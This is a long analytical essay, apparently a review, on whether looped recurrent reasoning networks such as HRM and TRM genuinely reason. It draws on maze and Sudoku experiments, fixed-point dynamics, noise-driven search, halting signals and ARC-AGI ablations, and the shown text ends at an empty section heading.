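A maze shows more clearly what the steps might be. Dead-end filling turns an open cell into wall if it has at most one open neighbour and is not the start or the goal. The method applies this rule to every cell at once and repeats until nothing changes. In the maze on the left, S is the start, G is the goal, # is wall and the dots are open. The numbers on the right show the pass in which the rule fills each cell.

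```
S . . . . . G        S . . . . . G
# # . # . # #        # # 2 # 4 # #
# # . # . . .        # # 1 # 3 2 1
```

The rule fills six cells in four passes, leaving only the path, and a fifth pass changes nothing. A dead-end corridor of k cells takes k passes to fill, so the longer corridor, which has four cells, takes four. The cell marked 4 starts with two open neighbours, like a cell on the path. Whether it leads anywhere depends on the far end of the corridor, and information from there travels one cell per pass.

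Each pass also amounts to a small argument. A cell with a single exit can't be on the way from S to G, because whoever enters it has to come straight back out. Once that cell is filled, the same argument applies to the cell next to it. Each filled cell is therefore a reason for filling another, whereas the intermediate states of Newton's method were only rough versions of the answer. This is the defender's best example, because a process that followed this rule would take its steps in the same order as a proof, without writing anything down or having any notion of a proof.

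But k passes are necessary only if each cell can use information from its neighbours alone. A Transformer's attention doesn't have this limit, so it could in principle check a corridor in stretches of one cell, then two, then four, and finish in about log₂ k passes. Saunshi and colleagues showed that such shortcuts can fit 32 dependent steps into six loops. Their task was to take the last letter of a sequence, find its previous occurrence, read the letter that follows that occurrence, and repeat from that letter, 32 times. A one-layer Transformer looped six times got 99.5% right, against 49.0% for the same layer without looping. The number of steps a problem requires depends on how much each step can do, so we can't infer from the length of a path in Maze-Hard how many updates TRM needs to find it.

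### Loops compared with written steps

Chain of thought also avoids the limit imposed by fixed depth, because the model reads each token it writes before computing the next. It can therefore serve as a standard for judging repeated latent updates, at least for people who accept that language models reason when they write out their steps.

Writing down the filled cells of the maze above one at a time would take six steps, whereas the parallel rule took four passes. Xu and Sato prove a general version of this. They represent a computation as a graph whose nodes are intermediate results and whose arrows show which results depend on which. Chain of thought can carry out the computation in a number of steps proportional to the number of nodes, and a looped Transformer can do so in a number of loops proportional to the longest chain of arrows. The looped network has to be larger because it computes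 many nodes at once. With only (log n)ᵏ written steps, chain of thought stays within TCᵏ⁻¹, one class below the looped network. It is strictly weaker only if the two classes differ, which is another unproven assumption. More written steps can close any such gap.

Xu and Sato also trained both kinds of model on four problems. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Problem | 4 loops | 8 loops | 32 written steps | 64 written steps |
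|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combining 64 shuffles | 0.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Whether two points in a network connect | 95.8 | 99.0 | 88.2 | 100.0 |
| Evaluating an arithmetic expression | 99.4 | 99.7 | 48.2 | 82.5 |
| Edits needed to turn one string into another | 72.9 | 90.7 | 87.5 | 94.8 |

A loop recomputes every position in the sequence, which is more work than a written step, so these columns don't compare equal amounts of computation. Xu and Sato argue that the waiting time is still similar because modern hardware can do the extra work in parallel. The chain-of-thought models also learned from the worked steps of an explicit algorithm, while the looped models did not.

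Written steps have the advantage that they can use randomness. A language model draws each token at random from its computed probabilities, so its chain of thought can carry out randomised algorithms. For example, it can estimate how many assignments satisfy a logical formula by sampling possible assignments and extrapolating from the ones that work. Latent updates, as Xu and Sato define them, involve no random choices. If randomness helps with this sort of counting (again, nobody has proved that it does), then chain of thought can efficiently estimate some quantities that no latent loop can estimate in a polynomial number of iterations. This limit applies to HRM, which makes no random choices as it runs, but it matters little for Sudoku because solving a puzzle doesn't require counting solutions.

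### Does training find such procedures?

The theorems only concern weights that could exist. A critic can accept them and still doubt that training ever produces those weights, so the defender has to answer with experiments.

On problems like those in training, repeated latent updates often arrive at something equivalent to reasoning. Saunshi and colleagues trained Transformers to add up to 32 three-digit numbers without intermediate steps. With 32 numbers to add, a single layer got 0.0% right, the same layer looped 12 times got 99.6%, and a network with 12 separate layers got 100%. They also tested language models trained on ordinary text. On tasks such as following a chain of variable assignments, a four-layer model looped six times scored 56.9%, compared with 47.5% for a model with 24 separate layers. On questions that test remembered facts, the looped model scored 6.7%, compared with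 11.2%. Looping therefore helped most with combining information and least with storing it, which fits the case for calling it reasoning. Saunshi and colleagues concede that "reasoning is not very well-defined" and that they don't know why looping has this effect.

A harder test is whether a network can solve larger problems than those it was trained on. In *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021) trained looped networks on easy problems and then ran them for longer on harder ones. The networks were convolutional, meaning that each layer combines only nearby cells, and each network looped a block of four layers. For comparison, the team built ordinary networks of the same shape in which every layer had its own weights.

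Schwarzschild and colleagues trained networks to mark, at each place in a string of bits, whether the number of 1s so far was odd or even. The training strings had 32 bits. On 40-bit strings, looped networks with an effective depth of 44 layers got 31.0% right and ordinary ones 24.8%. When the looped networks ran for more iterations than in training, they got over 90% of the longer strings right. Ordinary networks built with more layers, up to 528, got at most 53% right. On mazes, looped networks trained on 9×9 grids solved about half of a set of 13×13 grids, and more than 70% with five extra iterations. The gains on chess puzzles were modest, and it is less clear there that a harder puzzle needs more computation. Schwarzschild and colleagues compare the looped state to human working memory but say they are not proposing that the mechanisms are alike.

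Running these networks for much longer made their answers worse. In *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022) called this overthinking and made two changes to prevent it. They fed the original problem back in at every iteration, much as HRM and TRM do, so that the network couldn't lose it. They also ran the network for a random number of iterations and then trained it to improve whatever state it had reached, which discouraged behaviour tied to a particular iteration.

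Redesigned networks trained on 32-bit strings solved over 97% of 512-bit strings after about 200 iterations, while the earlier design solved none. Those trained on 9×9 mazes solved 97% of 59×59 mazes and 74 of 100 mazes at 201×201. Of the 26 failures, 20 were wrong by a single pixel.

Bansal and colleagues then interfered with the networks as they ran. When they erased the latent state after the network had solved a maze, it solved the maze again. When they replaced the state with one from a different maze, it went back to solving the maze in its input. When they flipped one bit of a string it had already processed, it revised its answer. The revision took longer when the bit came earlier in the string and affected more of the answer. The networks clearly corrected errors, and the delay suggests that changes spread along the string in order, as they would for a person carrying a running total.

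We can't assume all this applies to HRM and TRM, because they are not convolutional networks and their training and test puzzles are the same size. The maze network of Bansal and colleagues was also less general than its scores on large mazes suggested.

Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024), in *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, first confirmed that the network could solve mazes larger than those it was trained on. With 3,000 iterations, it solved all 100 test mazes at each of ten sizes up to 99×99. On 143,000 mazes of various kinds, its answers matched those of dead-end filling 98.8% of the time. Dead-end filling wrongly leaves closed loops in its answer, because no cell on a loop ever becomes a dead end, and the network made the same error. *NeuralSolver* (2024) includes pictures of another recurrent maze solver that also seems to start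 from the dead ends.

In the training mazes, though, the start had always been a dead end. When Knutson and colleagues allowed the start to have several open neighbours, accuracy on 9×9 mazes fell from 100% to 72%, and extra iterations didn't help. Dead-end filling solves such mazes, so the network can't have learned exactly that rule. A defender may answer that it learned a defective version, and that someone who follows a bad rule is still reasoning on Broome's account. That is fair, but the network must still follow some rule. Knutson and colleagues could find no pattern in these errors, except that they became more common as the start gained neighbours.

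They also qualified Bansal and colleagues' explanation of the networks' success, which was that the latent state converges to a fixed point. In some runs, the network kept alternating between two latent states, or circling through two loops of them, while the decoded answer remained correct.

In *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models*, Shakhvalieva, Kharchev and colleagues (2026) give the clearest evidence that expressive power and training are separate matters. They trained the same recursive network several times on arithmetic puzzles, varying only which updates the gradient passed through. Two of the resulting networks scored 99.6% and 96.3% on puzzles like those in training, but 17.9% and 71.2% on puzzles unlike them. Each setting had only one training run, so the exact figures may not be reliable, but the gap is very large for two networks that can express exactly the same functions.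 *DART* (2026) also changes how looped networks learn without changing their architecture, on the grounds that invalid solutions to a hard problem vastly outnumber valid ones. The case for calling latent updates reasoning is therefore strongest when it is made about particular trained networks, because this evidence doesn't support the general claim that looped networks reason.

### Thinking without words

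Most of the philosophical accounts discussed earlier, including Boghossian's, don't require reasoning to consist of statements. Some readers will still feel that it does, even if they accept that these networks carry out procedures.

Language models don't compute in words either. *The Weight of Silence* (2026), a study of latent reasoning in chess, explains that a model writes by computing an array of numbers and collapsing it into a single word, which it then reads back in. A model that feeds the array back directly skips the collapse, so the array can in principle keep several possible continuations open at once. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025) adds that latent steps may follow routes that have no natural expression in language, but that they are harder to interpret.

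One argument is that latent steps and written steps should be judged alike. Saunshi and colleagues proved that for any ordinary Transformer that writes m steps of chain of thought, a slightly larger looped Transformer with m blank positions to work in can reach the same result in m loops. (The proof covers only models that always choose the most probable token, so it leaves out randomised algorithms.) The looped network goes through the same steps in its latent state, one per loop. An accountant who stops writing down the subtotals is still adding, so if the written steps are good reasoning, it would be odd to call only the model that prints them a reasoner.

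I think this argument succeeds against anyone who accepts chain of thought as reasoning and rejects latent updates only because they aren't written out. It gives weaker support to the claim that TRM reasons, because the looped network in the proof has weights chosen to copy the written steps one by one, whereas TRM learned from puzzles and solutions without seeing any steps. The capacity to hold several candidates at once may also go unused, and *The Weight of Silence* itself argues on causal grounds that a chess model's weights matter more than its latent scratchpad.

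### When a step is an inference

A process can need many dependent steps even if none of them is an inference. In Conway's Game of Life, each cell of a grid lives or dies depending on its neighbours. Finding the hundredth generation may take a hundred updates, each of which depends on the one before, but nobody would say the grid is reasoning.

The defender can answer that a maze solver's updates serve to find a path, and so can help or hinder, whereas the Game of Life has no problem to solve. According to Shakhvalieva and colleagues, Asadulaev and colleagues (2026) interpret recurrent updates as policy improvement, which offers one way to develop this answer. The term comes from reinforcement learning, where a policy gives each available action a probability, and improving it means shifting probability towards actions that lead to better results. TRM's draft answer similarly gives each possible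 symbol a probability in each cell. If TRM's updates are policy improvement, each one should shift probability towards better symbols, and we can judge an update by whether it does.

A process can have such a standard without having reasons for its updates. Newton's method also improves its guess at every step once it is close. The information that produces the improvement, such as the fact that a row already contains a 7, would make an update an inference. Dead-end filling uses information of this kind, because each filled cell allows the rule to fill the next one. So it matters a great deal whether the network built by Bansal and colleagues works that way. But the 98.8% agreement is between finished answers, and two procedures can agree on the answer to every maze without sharing any intermediate steps.

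## Do the updates refine an answer or guess until one fits?

HRM produces a complete grid after every outer step, and Ren and Liu compared these successive grids with the correct Sudoku solution. If the loop refines an answer, each grid should be a little better than the one before. But on individual puzzles, they found long stretches without improvement, after which HRM either solved the puzzle suddenly or never solved it. They concluded that HRM appears to be "guessing" instead of reasoning.

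### Sudokus with one blank cell

Ren and Liu's strangest result is that HRM sometimes fails very easy puzzles. They took completed Sudokus, erased one row or a single cell, and gave them to an HRM trained on Sudoku-Extreme. A beginner can fill a single blank with the one digit missing from its row. HRM reached and kept the correct answer only about 75% of the time. In some runs it had the right grid after one or two outer steps and then changed correct digits to wrong ones. More rarely, it never got the grid right. It can also overwrite the clues, because nothing in the architecture forces it to copy them into its answer.

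The likely reason is that HRM had very little training on such grids. All its training puzzles are very hard, and training pushes every outer step to solve them outright. Nearly finished grids appear only late in training, once the early steps pass partial solutions to later ones. On hard test puzzles, which resemble the training puzzles, HRM's answer stayed the same once it was right.

For each training puzzle, Ren and Liu added an easier copy with a random share of the blanks filled in. This removed the failures on very easy puzzles and raised accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme from 55.0% to 59.9%.

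These failures are strong evidence that the original HRM had not learned the rules of Sudoku in a general form. They are weaker evidence that it guesses, because a process that guessed digits and checked them against the rules would solve a one-blank puzzle most easily.

### Plateaus and sudden solutions

HRM's average error across all the test puzzles falls smoothly from one outer step to the next. On a single puzzle, the error drops quickly to a fairly low value, then either stays there or, after many steps, falls abruptly to zero.

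The two patterns are compatible. Suppose each of ten puzzles has 20 wrong cells until the loop suddenly solves it, and the loop solves one more puzzle at each outer step. The average number of wrong cells falls from 20 to 18 to 16 and so on, although no puzzle improves gradually. An average curve therefore can't show that the loop refines its answers.

Ren and Liu also plotted the path of the latent state for individual puzzles, along the two directions in which it varied most. They distinguish four kinds of path and illustrate each with one puzzle.

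| Kind | What the latent state does | Decoded answer |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial success | Reaches its resting place within a few outer steps | Correct almost from the start |
| Non-trivial success | Lingers near one point, then leaps away | Wrong until the leap, then correct |
| Trivial failure | Wanders or oscillates | Wrong throughout |
| Non-trivial failure | Settles at a spurious fixed point | Wrong throughout |

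Ren and Liu took a puzzle that HRM had solved after a delay and restarted the network from many states around the wrong fixed point and the correct one. States that began nearer the correct one reached it in one or two outer steps, while those nearer the wrong one stayed there for a long and variable time, or forever. They summarize that HRM sticks to the first fixed point it reaches, which is usually the one closest to its starting state.

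This can't be quite right for the delayed successes, because HRM makes no random choices as it runs, so a state drawn into a stable fixed point would never leave. A saddle point fits better, since a latent state can approach it from most directions and escape along a few, much as a marble on a horse's saddle rolls towards the middle from the front or back but falls off at the sides. Lai, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Fractal basins trap latent reasoning*, found such points in several related networks. Slow runs passed close to them, while fast runs went more directly to the solution. The Sudoku grids decoded near saddle points were almost correct but contained repeated digits. In mazes, saddle points corresponded to dead ends.

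Lai and colleagues also watched saddle points form. They trained a small looped Transformer to solve eight equations in eight unknowns, using arithmetic that keeps only the remainder after division by 3. Early in training, most of the stable fixed points were wrong answers, and the latent state moved smoothly to the nearest one. After about 150,000 training steps, the wrong answers lost their stability and became saddle points, and the share of problems solved jumped. Small disturbances of the state now grew for a while in the unknowns that require several steps of elimination, but not in those that direct substitution can solve. At least in this toy problem, the state began to wander when the network became able to leave wrong answers.

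### Counting conflicts

Why would a wrong grid hold the latent state at all? Ren and Liu suggest that it is nearly legal, and they measure this with a conflict count:

E(ŷ) = Σᵤ Σ_d max(0, count(d, u) − 1)

Here ŷ is the decoded grid, u runs over its rows, columns and blocks, and count(d, u) is the number of times the digit d appears in u. Each extra copy of a digit in a row, column or block adds one to E, so E is zero exactly when none of them repeats a digit.

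A small Sudoku shows how the count can mislead. Each row, column and 2×2 block must contain the digits 1 to 4. Suppose only the first two cells of the top row were blank, and the correct digits were 1 and 2. The grid on the left has them swapped.

```
2 1 | 3 4        1 1 | 3 4        1 2 | 3 4
3 4 | 1 2        3 4 | 1 2        3 4 | 1 2
----+----        ----+----        ----+----
2 1 | 4 3        2 1 | 4 3        2 1 | 4 3
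4 3 | 2 1        4 3 | 2 1        4 3 | 2 1

  E = 2            E = 3            E = 0
```

In the left-hand grid, the first column has two 2s and the second column has two 1s, so E = 2. Correcting only the first cell gives the middle grid. This fixes the first column, but the top row, the second column and the top-left block each have two 1s, so E rises to 3. Correcting the other cell as well brings E to 0. No change to a single cell of the left-hand grid lowers E, so a process that changed one cell at a time and accepted only improvements would stay there.

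Ren and Liu found a similar barrier in HRM. For one puzzle, they moved in a straight line through latent space from the wrong resting place to the correct one and decoded the grid along the way. The conflict count E rose slightly before it dropped to zero. They say it would be premature to conclude that HRM minimises E. That seems right, because a network trained on finished Sudokus may produce grids with few conflicts just because its training targets had none. E also ignores the clues, so a legal grid that altered one of them would still score zero.

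### From 55.0% to 96.9%

If the starting point decides where HRM gets stuck, starting somewhere else should help. Ren and Liu first tried disturbing the latent state directly, but this usually made the network behave erratically, so they varied the input and the weights instead.

Relabelling changes the input by renaming the digits throughout a puzzle, so that every 3 becomes a 7, for example, and then reverses the renaming in the answer. Ren and Liu used nine relabelled copies of each puzzle. To vary the weights, they used ten checkpoints, copies of the network saved about 1,000 training steps apart during the same training run. They counted a run only if the halting signal had stopped it within the step limit, and took the most common answer among those runs as the final answer.

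| Method | Accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme (%) |
|---|---|
| Original HRM | 55.0 |
| Ten checkpoints | 64.2 |
| Relabelled inputs | 73.2 |
| Checkpoints and relabelled inputs | 85.4 |
| Easier training puzzles | 59.9 |
| Easier training puzzles and checkpoints | 79.3 |
| Easier training puzzles and relabelled inputs | 78.4 |
| All three | 96.9 |

The methods also raised accuracy on Maze-Hard from 74.5% to 93.3%, with swapping the start and the goal taking the place of relabelling. Using the checkpoints alone raised it to 92.1%. Successful maze runs were nearly always short, and failures came mainly from instability rather than a spurious fixed point.

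Ren and Liu take the benefit of repeated attempts as further evidence of guessing, since the number of attempts typically matters less to someone who deliberates. The relabelling result is more damaging to HRM as evidence against transfer, whether or not the model is guessing. Renaming the digits doesn't change the rules of Sudoku, so a solver that used only the rules would do equally well on every relabelled copy. HRM's success often depends on the names, even though its training set included relabelled puzzles.

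### TRM after 512 outer steps

More steps don't help a run that is trapped at a spurious fixed point. Krishna and colleagues ran TRM for 512 steps on hard Sudokus, and their results suggest that most failures are not of this kind. The attention version had left 408 puzzles unsolved at step 16. It later solved 283 of them, half of those by step 62. On the other 125, its latent state was still changing strongly at the end, which resembles Ren and Liu's trivial failures more than a state stuck at a wrong answer.

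The solutions were just as sudden as in HRM. Krishna and colleagues aligned the runs at the step where each puzzle was solved. When the attention version solved a puzzle late, the part of the state that holds the draft answer typically changed by about 24% of its size in the step before the solution and by 88% in the solving step. For 99.3% of these puzzles, the change in the solving step was the largest up to that point. Earlier changes to the decoded grid were common, but they came with much smaller changes to the latent state. After the solution, the changes to the state shrank by more than a factor of ten.

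Solved puzzles nearly always stayed solved, and the version without attention never lost any of its 919 solutions.

Krishna and colleagues calculated how one outer step changes a tiny disturbance of the latent state, and found that a solved state is stable along its own path but not in every direction. After a solution, a disturbance along the path the state is already following typically shrinks to about 0.3 of its size in the attention version, so each movement is shorter than the last and the state comes to rest. In the worst direction, a disturbance grows about 27-fold in one step. Later steps undo this growth in the attention version, leaving about a tenth of the original disturbance after 16 steps. In the version without attention, the disturbance is still almost twice its original size by then, although that estimate is uncertain.

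HRM moved away from correct answers on very easy Sudokus, while TRM kept them on very hard ones. These findings are compatible because both the networks and the puzzles differ. Krishna and colleagues also tried 100 easy Sudokus, and both TRMs solved all of them within 16 steps. But even these had at least 46 blanks, so they don't show what TRM would do with a very easy puzzle. Results also vary between training runs. A second TRM with attention had solved 52.1% of its puzzles at step 16 and 72.6% at step 512. It therefore solved only 43% of the puzzles it had left unfinished at step 16, compared with 69% for the first.

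Counting a puzzle as solved as soon as the network produces a correct grid requires knowing the solution, which someone using the network wouldn't. For Sudoku this hardly matters, because anyone can check that a grid keeps the clues and repeats no digit in any row, column or box, and only one grid passes. An ARC-AGI task has no such check, so a user would have to rely on some signal from the network that it had finished.

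### What "guessing" could mean

The hard puzzles in these runs have 55 to 60 blank cells. Filling 55 blanks at random gives the correct grid about once in 3 × 10⁵² attempts, so neither network can be guessing at random. Ren and Liu must mean "guessing" as a structured search that moves between nearly legal grids until it reaches a legal one. They would probably agree, since their complaint is that HRM "does not really strategize its search".

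Even as a search, the loop doesn't behave like a series of fresh guesses. The attention version solved about 141 of its 408 unfinished puzzles between steps 17 and 62. If every outer step had the same chance of solving each unsolved puzzle, that rate would leave only about 4 unsolved at step 512, but 125 remained. Either some puzzles are far harder for the network than others, or some runs get stuck.

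A sudden solution can come from reasoning as well as from guessing. A person may spend ten minutes ruling out candidates without writing a digit, then fill most of the grid in one minute. Measured by the correct digits on the page, the error would plateau and then drop suddenly. A backtracking program can show the same pattern, because it may carry a wrong digit from an early cell for a long time before it finds the contradiction. Unlike a mere guesser, both the person and the program make progress that the current answer doesn't show. Whether HRM and TRM also do this depends on what their latent states contain, which experimenters can test by deleting or freezing parts of those states.

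Krishna and colleagues found a hint that TRM's output contains more information about the solution than the grid it prints. The second attention version had solved 531 of the 1,000 puzzles in an earlier 16-step test. They kept its four most probable digits for each blank instead of only the top one, and a backtracking program searched these candidates for a legal grid. The program solved 754 puzzles, but only 537 with three candidates per blank. It could have solved every puzzle without TRM, so this result doesn't show whether TRM can search. But in 223 of the puzzles TRM had failed, its output ranked the correct digit among the top four for every blank. Krishna and colleagues chose the number four using the same puzzles, so the gain may be somewhat smaller on new ones.

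The benefit of repeated attempts is also weak evidence for guessing. The conventional solver behind Sudoku-Extreme's difficulty ratings has to guess and backtrack. With a time limit and a random order for trying digits, it too would succeed more often with more attempts. Unlike a mere guesser, it records what it has ruled out and never repeats a failed guess within a run. TRM's failures show little sign of such a record, and its state can oscillate in the same region for the whole run.

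The puzzles that are hard for TRM also seem to differ from those that are hard for a conventional solver. The solver needed a median of 20 guesses on puzzles that TRM's attention version never solved, and 27 on those solved within 16 steps. If TRM were running a similar search in its latent state, the puzzles it failed should have needed more guesses than the ones it solved.

### Adding noise to the search

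*Probabilistic Tiny Recursive Model* (Sghaier, Parviz and Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2026) adds a random search, whose size is easy to control, to ordinary trained TRMs. The method adds random noise to the latent state at every outer step, runs many copies in parallel, and selects the answer with the highest halting signal. TRM tolerated the noise, although this kind of direct disturbance had made HRM erratic. With 100 copies and 64 outer steps, TRM's accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme rose from 87.3% to 98.75%. On one puzzle that TRM failed without noise, 92 of 100 noisy runs stayed in the same region of wrong answers, while 8 left it and reached the correct answer.

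Sghaier and colleagues also compared many short runs with one long run. Their test set contained 49 logic puzzles of five types from a collection called Pencil Puzzle Bench.

| Runs | Outer steps per run | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1, without noise | 16 | 62.6 |
| 1, without noise | 1,600 | 69.4 |
| 100, with noise | 16 | 89.8 |

One run of 1,600 steps takes as much computation as 100 runs of 16. If every outer step were an independent guess, and TRM kept a correct answer once it had found one, the last two rows would be about equal. The large gap between them is good evidence that later steps depend on earlier ones. Here that dependence is mostly harmful, because a long run carries its early mistakes into later steps.

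Most of the gain comes from noise in the early steps, especially the first. Randomly sampling digits from the final output, without disturbing the latent state, produced almost no new correct answers. This suggests that the fault is mainly in the latent state the run has reached, not in the last step of reading digits from it. Lai and colleagues found that on hard problems even a tiny change to the starting state can multiply the time to a solution. A map of starting states, coloured by how long each takes, is fractal, with slow and fast regions interleaved at ever finer scales. This sensitivity helps explain why a little noise can lead a failing run to the correct answer.

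Noise also lets TRM find more than one answer. In the N-Queens puzzle, queens must be added to a partly filled chessboard so that none attacks another. Sghaier and colleagues trained TRM only on boards with a single valid completion and tested it on boards that mostly had several. With 20 noisy runs on 10×10 boards, accuracy rose from 82.4% to 94.9%, and the runs found 77% of the valid completions on average. A table of memorised answers wouldn't produce several solutions to one board, since each training board had only one.

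According to Sghaier and colleagues, a small study by Efstathiou and Balwani (2026) also adds noise to TRM on Sudoku, but only to the initial latent state. In their title, Efstathiou and Balwani describe recursive reasoning as "attractor landscape search". An attractor is a state or region that draws nearby states towards it. Baek and colleagues (2026) instead train a generative version of TRM, called GRAM, which samples its latent state at random. Glass and colleagues class GRAM as a latent-variable generative model, meaning that it learns a probability distribution over hidden states instead of computing a single one. Sghaier and colleagues say it improves performance on several tasks but requires retraining. All three methods treat the latent space as something to search, which supports Ren and Liu's description of the process better than it supports their conclusion.

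### Does the halting signal show that an answer is right?

A hundred runs are useful only if something can pick out the correct answer. TRM's halting signal should be able to, because it is trained to predict whether the current answer is exactly right.

On Pencil Puzzle Bench, the halting signal predicts very well whether a run's answer is correct. Sghaier and colleagues report final values that correspond to a probability near 100% for correct runs and near 0% for incorrect ones. When a run plateaus before solving a puzzle, the signal stays low and then jumps at the solving step. In a larger validation set, at least one of 100 noisy runs was correct for 96.0% of the puzzles. Choosing the answer by the halting signal solved 94.6% of the puzzles and choosing the most common answer solved 86.2%, so the signal can identify a correct answer even when the most common one is wrong.

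Correct answers are harder to pick out on mazes. On Maze-Hard, at least one run matched the answer key for 95.7% of the mazes, but choosing by the halting signal matched it for only 84.5%, and choosing the most common answer for 87.0%. Some of that gap arises because some mazes have several shortest paths. If any shortest path counts, at least one run was correct for 98.0% of the mazes, the halting signal's choice for 91.3%, and the most common answer for 93.2%, so choosing by the signal still misses many correct answers. The signal also becomes unreliable when noise takes the latent state too far from its usual range. On Sudoku, choosing by the signal gave 98.5% with moderate noise and 80.0% with the strongest noise tested, while the most common answer stayed within four points of 98.5%.

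A signal that can rank finished answers may still be a poor guide to when to stop. Movahedi, Milovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Fixed-Point Reasoners*, turned on TRM's halting signal at test time. TRM stopped sooner on Sudokus with fewer blanks, but overall it stopped either too early, which lowered accuracy, or too late, which wasted computation. They also trained TRM on a version of the cup problem with lists of 32 shuffles and tested it on lists of 128. With an added layer that combines neighbouring items, TRM got 91.4% right when it used its full budget of steps, but 65.3% when the halting signal determined when it stopped. On lists longer than those in training, the signal often marked unfinished work as finished.

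Movahedi and colleagues replaced it with a rule that needs no training. If z is the latent state and f(z) is the state after one more update, their network stops when

r = ‖z − f(z)‖ / ‖f(z)‖

falls below a small threshold, such as 0.1. The bars stand for the size of the largest entry, so r measures how much the state is still changing. (A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.) Their network solves 94.2% of Sudoku-Extreme with about 7 million parameters, uses more updates on harder puzzles and needs fewer than TRM does with its halting signal on.

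But a spurious fixed point would pass this test too, so stopping at convergence works only if training has removed most of those points. Es'kin and Smorkalov (2026), in *Dynamical Systems Theory Behind a Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, train for a related property by adding penalties that push the latent state towards a stable equilibrium. Their network reaches 93.7% on Sudoku-Extreme with 5 million parameters and 85.4% with only 260,000. The convergence threshold can also stop a run too early. *Spherical Fixed-Point Reasoners* (2026) reports tests in which two convergence-based networks, one built by Movahedi and colleagues, continued for 400 updates on 512 Sudokus. In both networks, accuracy was still rising after the average stopping point.

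The halting signal is good evidence that the latent state differs between right and wrong answers, but not that this difference causes any correction, because HRM and TRM only compute the signal from the latent state and never feed it back. The updates themselves are better evidence of correction. In the long runs of Krishna and colleagues, TRM almost always left correct grids alone and kept changing wrong ones. It had no access to the solution, so something in its latent state must correlate with correctness. This could be the absence of repeated digits, or merely a resemblance to the states that produced finished grids in training.

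## How much of the ARC-AGI score comes from recursion?

HRM and TRM are known largely for their ARC-AGI scores, which depend on much besides recursion. In August 2025, ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, tested HRM on new tasks and varied or replaced its components one at a time. Repeating the outer step accounted for about half the score, but most of that benefit came from repeating it during training. When the trained network was run on test puzzles, the later outer steps added only a few points.

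HRM's score held up fairly well on hidden tasks. It solved 32% of 100 hidden ARC-AGI-1 tasks, compared with a claimed 41% on the public ones. ARC Prize says that a network overfitted to the public tasks could have scored about 10% or less. The drop is hard to interpret further because the two sets are not matched for difficulty, and a score on 100 tasks can vary by about nine points either way by chance. On ARC-AGI-2, HRM solved 2% of the hidden tasks, which ARC Prize does not count as meaningful progress.

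### Loops in training and loops at test time

The table gives three of ARC Prize's comparisons on the public tasks, in percent. Jolicoeur-Martineau quotes the figures in the first two rows from the analysis.

| Comparison | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| One outer step, or repeated outer steps | 19 | 39 |
| Ordinary Transformer, or HRM's fast and slow modules | 35.7 | 39.0 |
| Training on the evaluation tasks' examples only, or on other tasks as well | 31 | 41 |

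Going from one outer step to two added 13 points to the score, and going from one to eight doubled it. HRM's two modules mattered much less. The ordinary Transformer with the same number of parameters came within about five points of HRM's score without any tuning, but it was also a looped network because ARC Prize ran it inside the same outer loop. With a single outer step, the two networks tied. HRM does more computation per outer step, which may explain part of its small lead.

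ARC Prize then separated the effect of outer steps in training from their effect at test time. It compared two HRMs that each took one outer step on the test puzzles. The model trained with up to 16 outer steps scored more than 15 points higher than the model trained with only one. Adding that gain to the 19% in the table gives at least 34% before the network refines its answer. The other 15 outer steps at test time can therefore account for only about five points of the final 39%.

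Training HRM with many steps improves even its first step, and a comparison in *Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (Ge, Liao and Poggio, 2025) suggests why. The paper likens HRM to a consistency model, a type of image generator that learns to turn a picture with any amount of noise into the finished picture in one jump. HRM is likewise trained to reach the full answer in each outer step. It therefore trains on every puzzle from many starting points, good and bad, which could make its first attempt better, though nobody has tested this explanation directly.

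Ge and colleagues also removed HRM's slow module and gave the fast one eight layers instead of four. The simpler network did as well as the original or slightly better, and finished its run in 1 hour 48 minutes instead of 4 hours 21 minutes. They name Sudoku as the task in these experiments, so their result agrees with ARC Prize's on a different kind of puzzle. They found that HRM did best when every puzzle got the maximum number of steps, and they ask whether it is "truly recurrent" or works like a very deep ordinary network. For a fixed number of steps, the two differ only in that the looped network uses the same weights each time.

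### Does it matter that the weights are shared?

In *Universal Reasoning Model*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) conclude that looped networks outperform standard Transformers because of recurrence rather than the more elaborate parts of HRM and TRM. They compared a block of four layers, looped eight times with the same weights, with a stack of 32 separate layers of the same width. Both do the same amount of computation, but the stack has eight times as many parameters. On ARC-AGI-1, with one attempt per input, the looped network scored 40.0% and the stack 23.75%.

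That is good evidence for looping, but it is unclear which loop is responsible. The eight loops all run inside an outer step, and Gao and colleagues do not state whether the unlooped stacks also repeated that outer step. If they did, the inner loop added 16 points, far more than ARC Prize found for HRM's inner loop. If they did not, the comparison measures both loops together and fits ARC Prize's results well. Some of the unlooped networks may also have trained badly, since one with 16 wider layers scored zero despite using as much computation as the others.

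Another of their experiments used a two-layer network that always looped eight times within an outer step, and varied only how many of those loops the gradient passed through during training. The network scored 22.5% when the gradient passed through only the last loop, 39.5% with the last five, and 36.25% with all eight. All these networks looped the same amount at test time, so looping doesn't produce a good score unless the network has been trained to use it.

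The complete Universal Reasoning Model scores 53.8% on ARC-AGI. Much of its lead comes from a small convolution that mixes information between neighbouring positions. The score falls to 45.3% without the convolution, and replacing the gated function inside each layer with a simpler one lowers it further, to 29.75%, although neither change affects the number of loops.

By contrast, most of the structure around the loop can be removed without lowering the score. The one-state network by Glass and colleagues, which beat TRM on Sudoku, also replaces TRM's nested loops with a single loop in each outer step. With two attempts per input, it scored 50.0% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8.3% on ARC-AGI-2, compared with TRM's published 44.6% and 7.8%. Glass and colleagues did not retrain TRM on ARC-AGI with their own training recipe, so some of the gain may come from the recipe. They tested the individual parts of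 their design only on Sudoku.

Adding more hierarchy has not helped so far either. In *Nested Shared-Operator Recursion on ARC-AGI-1*, Neri, Gaeta and colleagues (2026) gave HRM, TRM and the Universal Reasoning Model an extra state between the fast and slow levels, or a similar level of nesting, and found no consistent benefit. But they trained on a single GPU for far less time than the original teams, and their networks solved almost no tasks with or without the extra state, so the experiment can't settle whether more hierarchy helps.

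### Voting over altered copies

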